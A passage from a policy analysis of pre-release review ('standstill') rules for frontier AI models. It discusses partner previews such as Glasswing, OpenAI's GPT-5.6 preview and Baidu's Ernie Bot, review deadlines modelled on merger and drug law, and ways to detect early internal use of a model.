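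The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, the partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words). Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

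By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. These requirements matter more as more organisations join. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

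Glasswing shows how a preview without an end date can grow, although it did not breach a standstill, because no law required a review. In October Anthropic announced that the members would move into a larger verification programme, which has three tiers of access and also covers newer models. An arrangement for one unreleased model had become a regular way of supplying several. That may be a sensible way to handle dangerous models, but under a standstill the same growth would let a developer build a business on an unapproved model.

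### OpenAI's 13-day preview

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the release, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

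OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but it did not tell the public. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of partners at around 20. They could use the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The announcement listed prices, such as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol, the strongest model, and mentioned no free use for partners.

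The preview included some real testing. Outside experts continued to look for ways around the safeguards, and OpenAI wanted to learn how often those safeguards blocked legitimate work. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9* reports that the government ran additional tests and held more meetings with the company before agreeing to a wider release. OpenAI released the models on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, among others.

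Under the draft clause, the partners would have needed a derogation to use the models for their own work while officials were still testing them. The government's approval of the partners resembles a derogation, as does its same-day exemption of named partners from the June export order on Anthropic's models. But neither OpenAI nor the government published the criteria for choosing the 20 organisations. Outsiders can't tell whether the organisations helped the government reach its decision or simply got the models two weeks before their competitors.

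### Ernie Bot and China's filing rule

The Chinese internet company Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023. Members of the public needed an invitation code, and companies had to apply for API access. More than 30,000 companies applied within two hours, according to Baidu (2023). Later that month, Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* reported that more than 120,000 had applied and a first batch was testing a version for industry.

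On 22 August Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the company was "still waiting for the green light" for a large-scale rollout. Insider Monkey's transcript of the call, *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), shows how much Baidu could do while it waited. More companies had connected to Ernie Bot. Baidu had launched a coding assistant in June, and its own engineers used it widely. More than 100 organisations had tested the assistant, and some had decided to buy it. People testing a new AI feature in Baidu's document service spent twice as long there as before. Baidu had also released a better underlying model, Ernie 3.5.

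Approval came on 31 August, 168 days after the launch, and Baidu opened the chatbot to everyone that day. Li later described the approval as permission to deploy Ernie Bot "on a large scale" and to open its API to business customers. By November more than 10,000 companies were using the API each month, according to Insider Monkey's *Baidu, Inc. (NASDAQ:BIDU) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). The approval was worth a great deal commercially, but before it came Baidu had already carried out versions of three of the four acts in the running case: staff coding, access for selected companies and limited use by the public.

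This was not necessarily illegal. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August, so they applied for only the last 16 days of the wait. TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023) describes them as requiring a licence before release. Article 17 is less direct, requiring a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An April draft had required every provider to apply for the assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final article covers fewer services, relies on other state rules for the procedure, and omits the word "before", which a drafter who wants a standstill should keep.

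The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. In the running case, the developer's staff could therefore use the model to write code and generate training data from day 0, as they could under the American state laws.

The rules are less clear for the 50 companies. Article 22 counts supply through an API as providing a service, but the Measures don't define "the public", and a developer could argue that 50 chosen businesses are not the public even if those businesses serve millions of people. Baidu's behaviour doesn't settle the point, because it connected companies to Ernie Bot before the approval but said the approval allowed it to open the API to them.

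The Measures still apply in 2026, and filing has become routine. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement: providers must file their algorithms with the central internet regulator and their generative AI services with its provincial offices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services that had completed the national filing by the end of 2025. The total reached 988 by 30 June 2026, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Officials in Beijing have reduced the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is about the same as the 60-day review in the running case. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general clause on monitoring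 AI risks. DLA Piper, in *Artificial Intelligence in China*, thinks this could lead to further rules.

The Chinese system also has a simpler local registration for apps that call someone else's model through an API, but only if that model has already completed its filing. This should discourage customers from passing on early access to an unfiled model through a public product. An AI standstill could similarly allow a public product only if the model behind it has been approved.

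### How a customer becomes an evaluator on paper

The American state laws exempt access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Suppose the developer in the running case renames its 50 sales contracts "evaluation agreements" and adds a monthly ten-question feedback form. One of the companies then uses the model for a million customer conversations a day, which comes to 60 million conversations and two completed forms over the 60-day review. That access would probably not qualify for the exemption, because its main purpose is to serve the company's customers.

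The developer could still defend the label, because it learns from the forms, the errors its servers record and the requests its safeguards block. That defense may be honest. At the launch of Ernie Bot, Li expected user feedback, developers' API calls and new versions of the model to reinforce each other, and OpenAI described its preview partly as a test of how well legitimate users could work. A developer learns something about its model from nearly all commercial use, so a rule based only on purpose is unlikely to exclude any of it.

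It is more useful to ask whether the company would keep using the model after sending in its last report. If it would, it is a customer, whatever its contract is called, because an evaluator would stop once its work was finished. A reviewer can't observe such intentions directly, but it can impose conditions that an evaluator would easily accept and that would make access nearly useless to a customer.

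### Conditions for outside access

The following paragraphs would add such conditions to the draft clause:

> 15. Before approval, the developer may give an outside organisation access only for testing under paragraph 4, or for defensive work that the reviewer permits under paragraph 5. The reviewer must approve each organisation by name and publish the list, unless publication would endanger security. The organisation may not pay for access or promise to buy the model later, except that the reviewer may let a defender pay the direct cost of running the model. The developer may pay an evaluator a fee that does not depend on its findings. Each permission must state a maximum amount of output and an end date no later than the reviewer's decision. The organisation may not use the model or its outputs in a product or service, train another model on them or pass them to anyone else. However, an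 evaluator may report its findings, and must send them to the reviewer in full. A defender may repair software, distribute the repairs and report flaws to the software's maintainers. The developer must log all requests and outputs under these permissions and let the reviewer inspect the logs.

A limit on output separates evaluators from customers quite well. Suppose an evaluator needs 10,000 test tasks with 50,000 words of output each, or 500 million words. The company with a million conversations a day, at 500 words each, would use up that allowance on the first day. The limit works less well against a customer with a small but valuable task, such as a fund that asks for one investment analysis each morning. Paragraph 18 prohibits that use at any volume.

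The ban on payment removes the developer's most obvious reason to call a sale a test. But it can also make defensive work expensive for the developer. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits, which is more than a small company could offer. Paragraph 16 therefore lets the reviewer allow developers to charge defenders for direct costs, as drug sponsors may sometimes do. Charging list prices would go too far, because they can include a profit.

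Defenders also need an exception to the ban on sharing, so that they can send repairs to users and report flaws in open-source software to the volunteers who maintain it. The logs may describe thousands of unrepaired flaws, so the reviewer should inspect them on the developer's servers instead of collecting copies, which would be a very attractive target for thieves.

An end date would have changed Glasswing the most. The project could still have run for six months, but Anthropic would have had to request each extension and explain why defenders still needed a model the public could not have.

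### The 50 companies under these conditions

Suppose the developer's list contains 4 evaluators, 6 maintainers of widely used software, 15 companies that want to try the model in their products, and 25 that want it for ordinary work.

| Companies | What they may do during the review |
| --- | --- |
| 4 evaluators | Test the model from day 0, if the reviewer approved them before the filing |
| 6 software maintainers | Look for flaws and repair them, once the reviewer has checked their security |
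| 15 commercial testers | Send sample tasks to the developer, whose named testers run them and keep the answers |
| 25 preview customers | Sign contracts that start on approval |

Ten companies would get accounts and 40 would wait. The 15 commercial testers can still contribute realistic tasks from different industries, which would improve the developer's own tests. They don't get the model's answers back, since that would give them the benefit of the model without an account.

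Some companies will belong in more than one row. For example, a cloud company may maintain an operating system and also want the model for a product it sells. Its security team can have accounts, but its product team can't. Paragraph 18 mentions training because a customer may also be a competitor. Google, for instance, is a Glasswing launch partner and develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

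### Do partner previews favour large companies?

Developers and governments tend to choose large, well-known organizations as early users. Most of the Glasswing launch partners are among the biggest technology companies in the world. Two of them sell security products, so smaller security companies had to compete with rivals that could use a much better tool. In *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked how to get early access "without being a f500 or famous person", meaning a Fortune 500 company. That question has no obvious answer when the selection criteria are secret. OpenAI objected that the government's process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and defenders who needed them, and did not want the process to become the long-term default.

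The argument for early access is that defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, and that repairs to large companies' software often do the most good. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its 150 newer partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. When such a company repairs its software, its small customers are safer too, even if they never had access to the model. Waiting to give everyone access on the same day would be fairer to competitors, but defenders would lose their head start over attackers.

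This is a good argument for letting large companies repair their software early, but it doesn't justify giving them a general-purpose assistant for other work. The conditions in paragraph 18 would remove much of the unfair advantage. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's preview than for Glasswing, because the public doesn't know whether the 20 partners were defenders.

A head start is useful only if repairs are finished before the release. Anthropic reported in June that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. If a maintainer finds a flaw on day 30 and needs 45 days to repair it, a release on day 60 leaves users exposed for 15 days. Defenders should therefore start as early as possible, and the reviewer should ask how many serious flaws remain unrepaired before it approves a release. But it can't wait until all of them are repaired, because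 Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some of those might reach the public without safeguards.

Defenders can also be chosen more fairly than they were in either American preview. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and let open-source maintainers apply for access, which helped some groups that could not have paid. A reviewer could go further by publishing the criteria, accepting applications before a model is filed, and choosing defenders by how many people depend on their software. A two-person team that maintains a component used in millions of phones would then rank above a large bank that wants to check its own website.

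## Setting the review deadline and what follows if it passes

The draft clause forbids use until the reviewer decides, but it doesn't cover what happens if the reviewer is still testing on day 60. A law can treat silence as a yes, which lawyers call *tacit approval*, or as a no, so the developer must keep waiting. There are examples of both approaches in merger law and drug law.

### How long other reviewers get

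American merger review starts with a waiting period of 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders. If the agency does nothing in that time, the companies may complete the deal. If it wants to investigate further, it sends a *second request*, a large demand for documents and data. The wait then normally lasts until 30 days after both sides have substantially complied, so the companies partly control its length. After that, the agency has to go to court to block the deal. It can also sue later over a deal it let through.

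A buyer that expects a second request can, once per deal, withdraw its filing near day 30 and refile within two business days without paying another fee. The agency then gets another 30 days, and the companies may avoid an investigation that can last a year.

The European Commission has 25 working days for phase 1 of a merger review, or 35 if the companies offer changes to the deal or a member state asks to take over the case. If it has serious doubts, it opens phase 2, which lasts 90 working days and can be extended to 125. At their longest, the two phases together take about 32 weeks. If the Commission misses either deadline, the Merger Regulation treats the deal as approved. The Commission can avoid this by suspending the deadline when a company fails to supply information. It also gains time before the review starts, because companies usually discuss drafts with its staff for weeks or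 months before they formally notify.

Under drug law, a company can begin a first trial if the FDA has not responded after 30 days, but it can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within 10 months, or six for priority drugs, after a 60-day check that the application is complete. If the FDA misses that date, the company must still wait for a decision.

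Under the 1938 law, a company could also start selling a drug if the FDA let 60 days pass without acting on its application. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up thalidomide by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, since each new submission started another 60 days. This went on from September 1960 until the company withdrew the application in March 1962. Later that year, Congress required FDA approval before a drug could be sold, so public safety no longer depended on an official finding another gap in the application every two months.

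| Review | First deadline | Possible extension | If the reviewer is silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US merger | 30 days | Until 30 days after the companies answer a second request | The deal may go ahead, but the agency can still sue |
| EU merger, phase 1 | 25 working days | To 35 working days | The deal counts as approved |
| EU merger, phase 2 | 90 working days | To 125 working days | The deal counts as approved |
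| First US drug trial | 30 days | A clinical hold | The trial may begin |
| US drug sales | 10 months after the 60-day check | Three months for a major amendment | The company may not sell |

The two drug rules make sense together because a first trial involves a few dozen people under observation, so wrongly allowing it does limited damage, while wrongly allowing general sale could affect millions. An AI law could similarly set one default for a small stage and another for full release.

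### From 90 days to 30

The length of the American preview period for frontier models was negotiated. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes) reports that one draft of the order allowed up to 90 days before launch, while some AI companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. President Trump postponed signing the order in May because it "could've been a blocker". *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, then secured the 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory.

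The cut may be smaller than it looks. The leaked draft, as Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes it, counted back from a model's wider release, while the White House order counts back from the model's release to other trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the practical delay can exceed 30 days. If the partner phase were as short as OpenAI's 13-day preview, the delay would be 43 days.

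The order doesn't require the government to decide within those 30 days, so a participating developer can go ahead when they end. The framework may add further terms, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

### OpenAI's proposal and the missed deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the models and could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could deploy "without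 penalty".

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that such a gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The evaluator is most likely to miss a deadline when several developers file at once, and models are then released unexamined. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

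OpenAI partly anticipated this problem. It would make evaluations compulsory only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and it asks Congress to fund the agency properly. But capacity that is enough when the law passes may not be enough two years later. OpenAI's evaluator can't refuse a model, so the public loses only information and advice when a review misses its deadline. If a standstill borrowed the deadline rule and its reviewer could refuse models, the rule would sometimes release a model the reviewer was about to reject.

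Suppose five developers each file four models a year, and the reviewer can handle two 60-day reviews at a time. It finishes about 12 reviews a year and leaves eight undone. If a model is approved automatically when the deadline passes, those eight reach the public unreviewed. If a model can't be released until the reviewer approves it, the eight join a queue, and the last of them waits about 240 extra days. The default determines whether the public or the developers bear the shortage of review capacity, but removing the shortage takes more capacity or fewer filings.

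### The evaluator's budget and staff

CAISI, the American evaluator, would struggle with that workload. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and is now listed on the institute's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, part of it from a government loan. IFP estimates that a limited version of the centre needs $26 million a year, and that it would need $84 million to carry out all of its assigned tasks.

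Leadership is also a problem. The centre's director resigned in July after three months, and the head of the whole institute took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre in November as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

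FedScoop reports that Representative Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the centre's budget to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes another bill that would establish the centre in law with a small budget increase. Even $100 million might not be enough to meet tight deadlines. Khan expects the main limits to be the cost of hiring experts whom AI companies also want, and the cost of secure facilities for classified work. Running the tests takes comparatively little computing.

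### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can affect the quality of a review even when missing it counts as a refusal. The best evidence comes from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined the effects of those target dates.

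FDA drug approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. These estimates are very uncertain because such events are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result a lot.

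FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors, and that they found no significant link after correcting them. Carpenter and his colleagues reran the analysis with corrected data and maintained that the main pattern held. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion with the FDA's outside advisers.

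The bunching is hard to explain without the deadlines, but this evidence doesn't prove that haste caused the harm. Drugs weren't assigned to deadlines at random, and those that took reviewers until the last weeks may have been unusual in other ways. A regulator reviewing an AI model would probably feel more pressure than the FDA did if missing the deadline released the model automatically. It might approve a doubtful model with conditions on day 59 to keep it from being released without any on day 61.

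A reviewer can reduce this pressure by setting earlier deadlines for each part of its work. If it has to send the developer its main concerns by day 30, it can spend the last weeks checking the developer's fixes. A law could also require the reviewer to publish the dates of its decisions, so outsiders could look for the same bunching.

### The argument over compulsory review

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (May 2026), Castro argues against requiring developers to wait for government approval. He says developers often replace models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to approve a new aircraft. He also argues that officials could delay a company's products for political reasons, and that foreign developers would face fewer constraints and could publish models for anyone to download. Castro considers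 AI models closer to speech and publishing than to medicine, and says American law has long rejected government approval of what people publish. He would rather give CAISI more money for voluntary testing.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that review before release should be compulsory because a company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes. He also argues that the government already has a standing veto in practice, which it uses without published criteria, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. He wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. He agrees with Castro that CAISI needs more money, and proposes at least $100 million a year.

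The events of June weakened Castro's case, because developers faced unpredictable delays even without a compulsory review. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Castro's comparison with aircraft is also mainly an argument for a deadline, since an AI review need not last for years.

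His worry about politics is harder to answer. If a regulator's silence counts as a refusal, officials can punish a company by doing nothing, without giving a reason that a court could examine. A legislature that chooses this default should therefore let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

Free speech law is another reason to set a fixed deadline. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a film censor must, within a short, fixed period, either license a film or go to court. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. If they decided that it did, an open-ended wait would be the part of a standstill they would be most likely to strike down.

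A compulsory review can bind any company that offers a model in the United States, but not someone who downloads weights published abroad. The better those foreign models are, the less a delay in the United States improves safety.

### What 60 days cost the developer

If the filed model would earn the developer $5 million a day more than the model it replaces, a 60-day wait would cost the developer $300 million, or 20 times the evaluator's annual funding. The developer could pay for the evaluator's entire year and still come out ahead if doing so shortened the review by four days.

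A 60-day wait shortens a model's six-month life by a third only if its successor arrives on the original date. If the developer releases a new model every 180 days and each one waits 60 days, the releases move from days 0, 180 and 360 to days 60, 240 and 420, and each model still sells for 180 days. The developer loses 60 days of extra income once, and afterwards its customers always have a model 60 days older than it could have been.

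The loss of a lead over competitors can matter more. If a rival will have an equally good model on day 90, a developer that releases on day 0 has 90 days alone in the market. A 60-day review cuts that to 30. If the rival also has to wait 60 days, the lead returns to 90. A review therefore does much more commercial damage when only some competitors face it, so developers have good reason to care whether the rule covers everyone.

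Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the review prevents. If one filed model in 20 had a serious fault that the review would catch, developers would lose $6 billion for each fault caught, at $300 million per wait. That is far too much to pay for finding ordinary mistakes, but not for preventing an attack that shut down hospitals or power grids across a country. The calculation leaves out what users lose by waiting, and some of each developer's $300 million would go to competitors. Still, it supports a narrow rule for the most dangerous models and letting the rest leave review quickly.

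### When a change restarts the clock

Developers repair and retrain models during a review, so the law has to specify which changes require more review time. Restarting the 60 days after every change would tempt a developer that found a fault on day 50 to conceal it and repair it after approval. But if changes never restarted the 60 days, a developer could begin the review with a half-trained model and replace it with the finished one on day 55.

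The FDA adjusts its review deadlines according to how much new material a company submits. A major amendment, such as a large new study, can add three months to the target date. When a company resubmits a rejected application, the agency aims to respond within two months if the new material is minor and six if it is substantial. OpenAI's proposal calls for clear thresholds for when later versions of a model need another evaluation, so that developers can keep releasing improvements.

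For the running case, the rules might look like this:

| Change during the review | Effect on the 60 days |
| --- | --- |
| A repair that leaves abilities and permissions as they were | None, or 10 more days if it arrives after day 50 |
| A new tool or permission, or a weaker safeguard | 20 more days to test what it changes |
| Further training that raises test results by an agreed amount | A new 60-day review |
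| No answer to the reviewer's question | The clock stops until the developer answers |

The third row is open to manipulation. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, told Axios that AI companies could try to "game" the benchmarks that a rule relies on. A developer might train a model to score just below the threshold. The reviewer should therefore keep some of its tests secret and be able to order a new review if those tests show a clear jump.

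The reviewer could abuse the last row by asking another question whenever it ran short of time. Kelsey achieved a good result by finding applications incomplete, but an official could do the same to a company that the government disliked. The reviewer should have to list any missing material within five days of filing, and later questions should stop the clock only if they concern something the reviewer could not have known by then.

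### Why longer reviews invite more early use

With a fixed penalty, early use becomes more profitable the longer a review lasts. Suppose secretly using the filed model for coding is worth $1 million a day to the developer, the reviewer has a 20% chance of discovering it, and the penalty is $200 million. The expected penalty is $40 million. Breaking the rule throughout a 30-day review would gain the developer $30 million, which is less than the expected penalty. Over 60 days it would gain $60 million, and a developer that cared only about money would do it. The chance of discovery probably rises with time, as more employees learn about the secret use, but it would have to reach 30% to cancel the gain.

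Long reviews also encourage companies to find lawful-looking ways around the wait. Canon and Toshiba used a two-step sale, and Baidu expanded company access before Ernie Bot was approved. A developer that expects an answer in three weeks has little reason to set up such a workaround.

### Choosing a default for the running case

A short first phase reduces the cost the most. The reviewer would spend the first 20 days testing for the worst dangers and clear models that raised no serious concern. If 70% of models leave after 20 days, 25% after 60 and 5% after 90, the average wait is 33.5 days, and the average cost to the developer falls from $300 million to about $168 million. An overworked reviewer might clear too much on day 20, as the FDA may have done before its deadlines, so the reviewer should only have to state a concern, not prove it, to open the second phase.

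Paid extensions help with capacity. When the reviewer needs more time, the developer could pay for additional staff, secure computers and outside testers, much as drug companies pay more than $4 million for the review of a new drug. The fee must be the same whether the reviewer approves or refuses, and it should go to the agency's general budget so that no reviewer's job depends on one company. But an extension gives the reviewer no reason to hurry if only the developer pays for it, so the reviewer could refund part of the fee for each week it is late through its own fault.

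Narrow permission is the best answer when the extra time has run out too. The developer gets the small, supervised uses that it can switch off, and nothing else. This puts some pressure on the reviewer without releasing an unexamined model to everyone. A suitable rule would be:

The reviewer must decide within 20 days whether to approve the model or begin a full review. A full review ends 60 days after filing. The reviewer may extend it once, by up to 30 days, if it publishes which kinds of tests are unfinished and why. If the reviewer has not decided by the deadline, the developer may begin the limited stages in its filed plan, but may not release the model generally or use its output to train another model. The developer may not begin any stage until it has corrected every serious danger that the reviewer has identified in writing. The developer may also ask a court to order the reviewer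 to decide.

The exception for an identified danger follows the FDA's rule that a trial on hold stays on hold even if the agency answers late. In the running case, if day 90 passed without a decision or an identified danger, 100 engineers could use the model for real tasks and store the results, and 1,000 members of the public could try it, then 100,000. The six software maintainers could keep repairing flaws. The training data, the 40 companies without accounts and the release to 5 million people would still have to wait for the reviewer's decision.

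## Finding out whether a system was used early

The earlier calculation of expected penalties assumed that the reviewer had a 20% chance of discovering secret coding. In practice, the chance of discovery would differ widely among the four acts in the running case.

A release to 5 million people becomes public within hours, because users post about a new model and journalists ask about it. If the system goes to 50 API customers, they may have signed confidentiality agreements, but hundreds of their employees would know, and some would mention it to colleagues or investors. The customers would also have invoices and server records that the developer does not control. If 5,000 of the developer's staff used the system for coding, this would be common knowledge inside the company but might stay there. Using the system to generate training data for its successor might involve five engineers, and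 nothing would leave the company until the successor came out months later.

Kwon and Casper list the signals that alert regulators to an external release: user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces none of these, which leaves regulators with a circular problem. They can demand information only from a company or about a model that the law covers. But coverage depends on facts such as training compute and current uses, which regulators can't demand until they have established coverage.

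The federal Risk Evaluation bill has this weakness, because officials would have to know whom to ask before they could request any materials. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break the bill's rules for years with a highly capable internal system. Nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

Filing solves this problem for the filed model, because the reviewer then knows it exists and can ask about it. The problem remains for unfiled models, such as one that the developer's staff have used for three months while the company prepares the application.

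### Registers, reports and a signed statement

New York requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years, so the state knows which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that the register does not show which internal systems those companies run, and that California has no register. A register of models would be more useful. If developers had to enter each model once its training passed a compute threshold, the reviewer could ask the same week what the company planned to do with it. The reviewer would then know which models to investigate, though an entry would not show whether any of the four acts had taken place.

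The quarterly summaries of internal risk under the state laws are a weak source because companies do not have to include the underlying test results or logs. Companies must file incident reports sooner, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and must state whether the incident involved internal use. If the developer reported on day 10 that the filed model had damaged a live system, the reviewer would also learn about the coding. But companies do not have to file an incident report when early use goes smoothly.

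During a standstill, the reviewer could ask the developer for a short weekly report on the number of users, how much computing power they used and any data sets the model produced. An inspector can later check these figures against the developer's records, which would be much harder with a general statement that risks are low.

The developer should also submit a signed statement with its filing that lists every current use of the model, its copies, its fine-tuned versions and the data it has produced. In American merger filings, a company representative must similarly certify under penalty of perjury that the filing is true, correct and complete. The statement would cover all four acts. A senior executive would have to ask each team before signing and could not easily claim later that nobody knew, though the statement would not prove that the developer was telling the truth.

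Staff should be able to read the statement. Kwon and Casper note that whistleblowers have to recognise a problem and understand why it matters to a regulator. An engineer who is using the filed model for product work doesn't need legal training to see that "no product team has access" is false.

### What logs can show

Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could keep continuous, auditable records of changes to their systems, test results and incidents, and let regulators inspect them. A standstill also needs logs showing who used the model, when and with what permissions, and how much computing each job used.

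With these two logs, a reviewer could quickly spot coding by 5,000 staff, accounts for 50 companies or traffic from the public. The logs would be much less useful for detecting that the system had written training data for its successor, because 50 million words of worked solutions would add only 0.5% to the 10 billion words in the testing plan. To detect this, the reviewer needs to know where the output went, so the developer should also keep a dated list of everything it uses to train the successor, including which model, if any, wrote each item.

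The reviewer can look for early use by checking a random sample of code changes. Suppose the filed model wrote 5% of the changes that the developer made to its products during the review. If the developer records which model wrote each change, checking 60 at random gives the reviewer about a 95% chance of finding at least one from the filed model, by the rule of three.

The law also has to specify how long developers must keep the logs. A successor trained on the filed model's output may come out six months after the decision, and the reviewer may have no reason to suspect anything before then. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, the evidence will be gone. Keeping them for two years after the decision seems a reasonable minimum.

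### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

An October 2026 proposal addresses the training data more directly than the state laws do. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework is meant to give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work.

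Regular disclosures of this kind would give a reviewer a baseline. Suppose a company reported that its current model wrote 40% of the training data for new models in the spring and almost none in the summer, although training continued at the same pace. The reviewer could ask what had replaced the current model as a source of data. The company would still be describing its own conduct, so the disclosures would be most useful alongside logs that an inspector could check.

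### Employees who report a breach

Kwon and Casper think that people inside the company may be the only reliable source of information about violations involving internal use. The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it during the review, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is more than 99% if 5,000 people use the system for coding, but only 0.5% if five engineers use it to produce training data.

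Legal protection affects the chance that someone will report early use. According to Kwon and Casper, the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most programmers don't have those responsibilities, so the rules don't cover them. If only 100 of the 5,000 were protected and nobody else dared to speak, the chance of a report would fall below 10%. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

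This gap may matter less for a standstill than for AI safety in general. California and New York also have general labour laws that protect employees who report violations of law to the authorities, and early use would violate the standstill. The protection is less certain for someone who reports a danger that no law forbids. Federal protection for private employees varies by industry and statute, so a federal standstill should include its own protection for people who report early use, including contractors and former staff.

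SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates on their investigation of each report. Such a report could lead the company to correct a mistake, such as a product team receiving access by accident. The channel is a poor way to expose early use that management has approved, because the report goes to the company first. A 60-day review may also end after only one or two updates, so employees need a direct, confidential way to report to the reviewer.

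### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator working in the developer's offices can look for evidence without waiting for an employee to come forward. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

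METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are better than those for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The contract for that review let Anthropic veto publication, although the company made no redactions.

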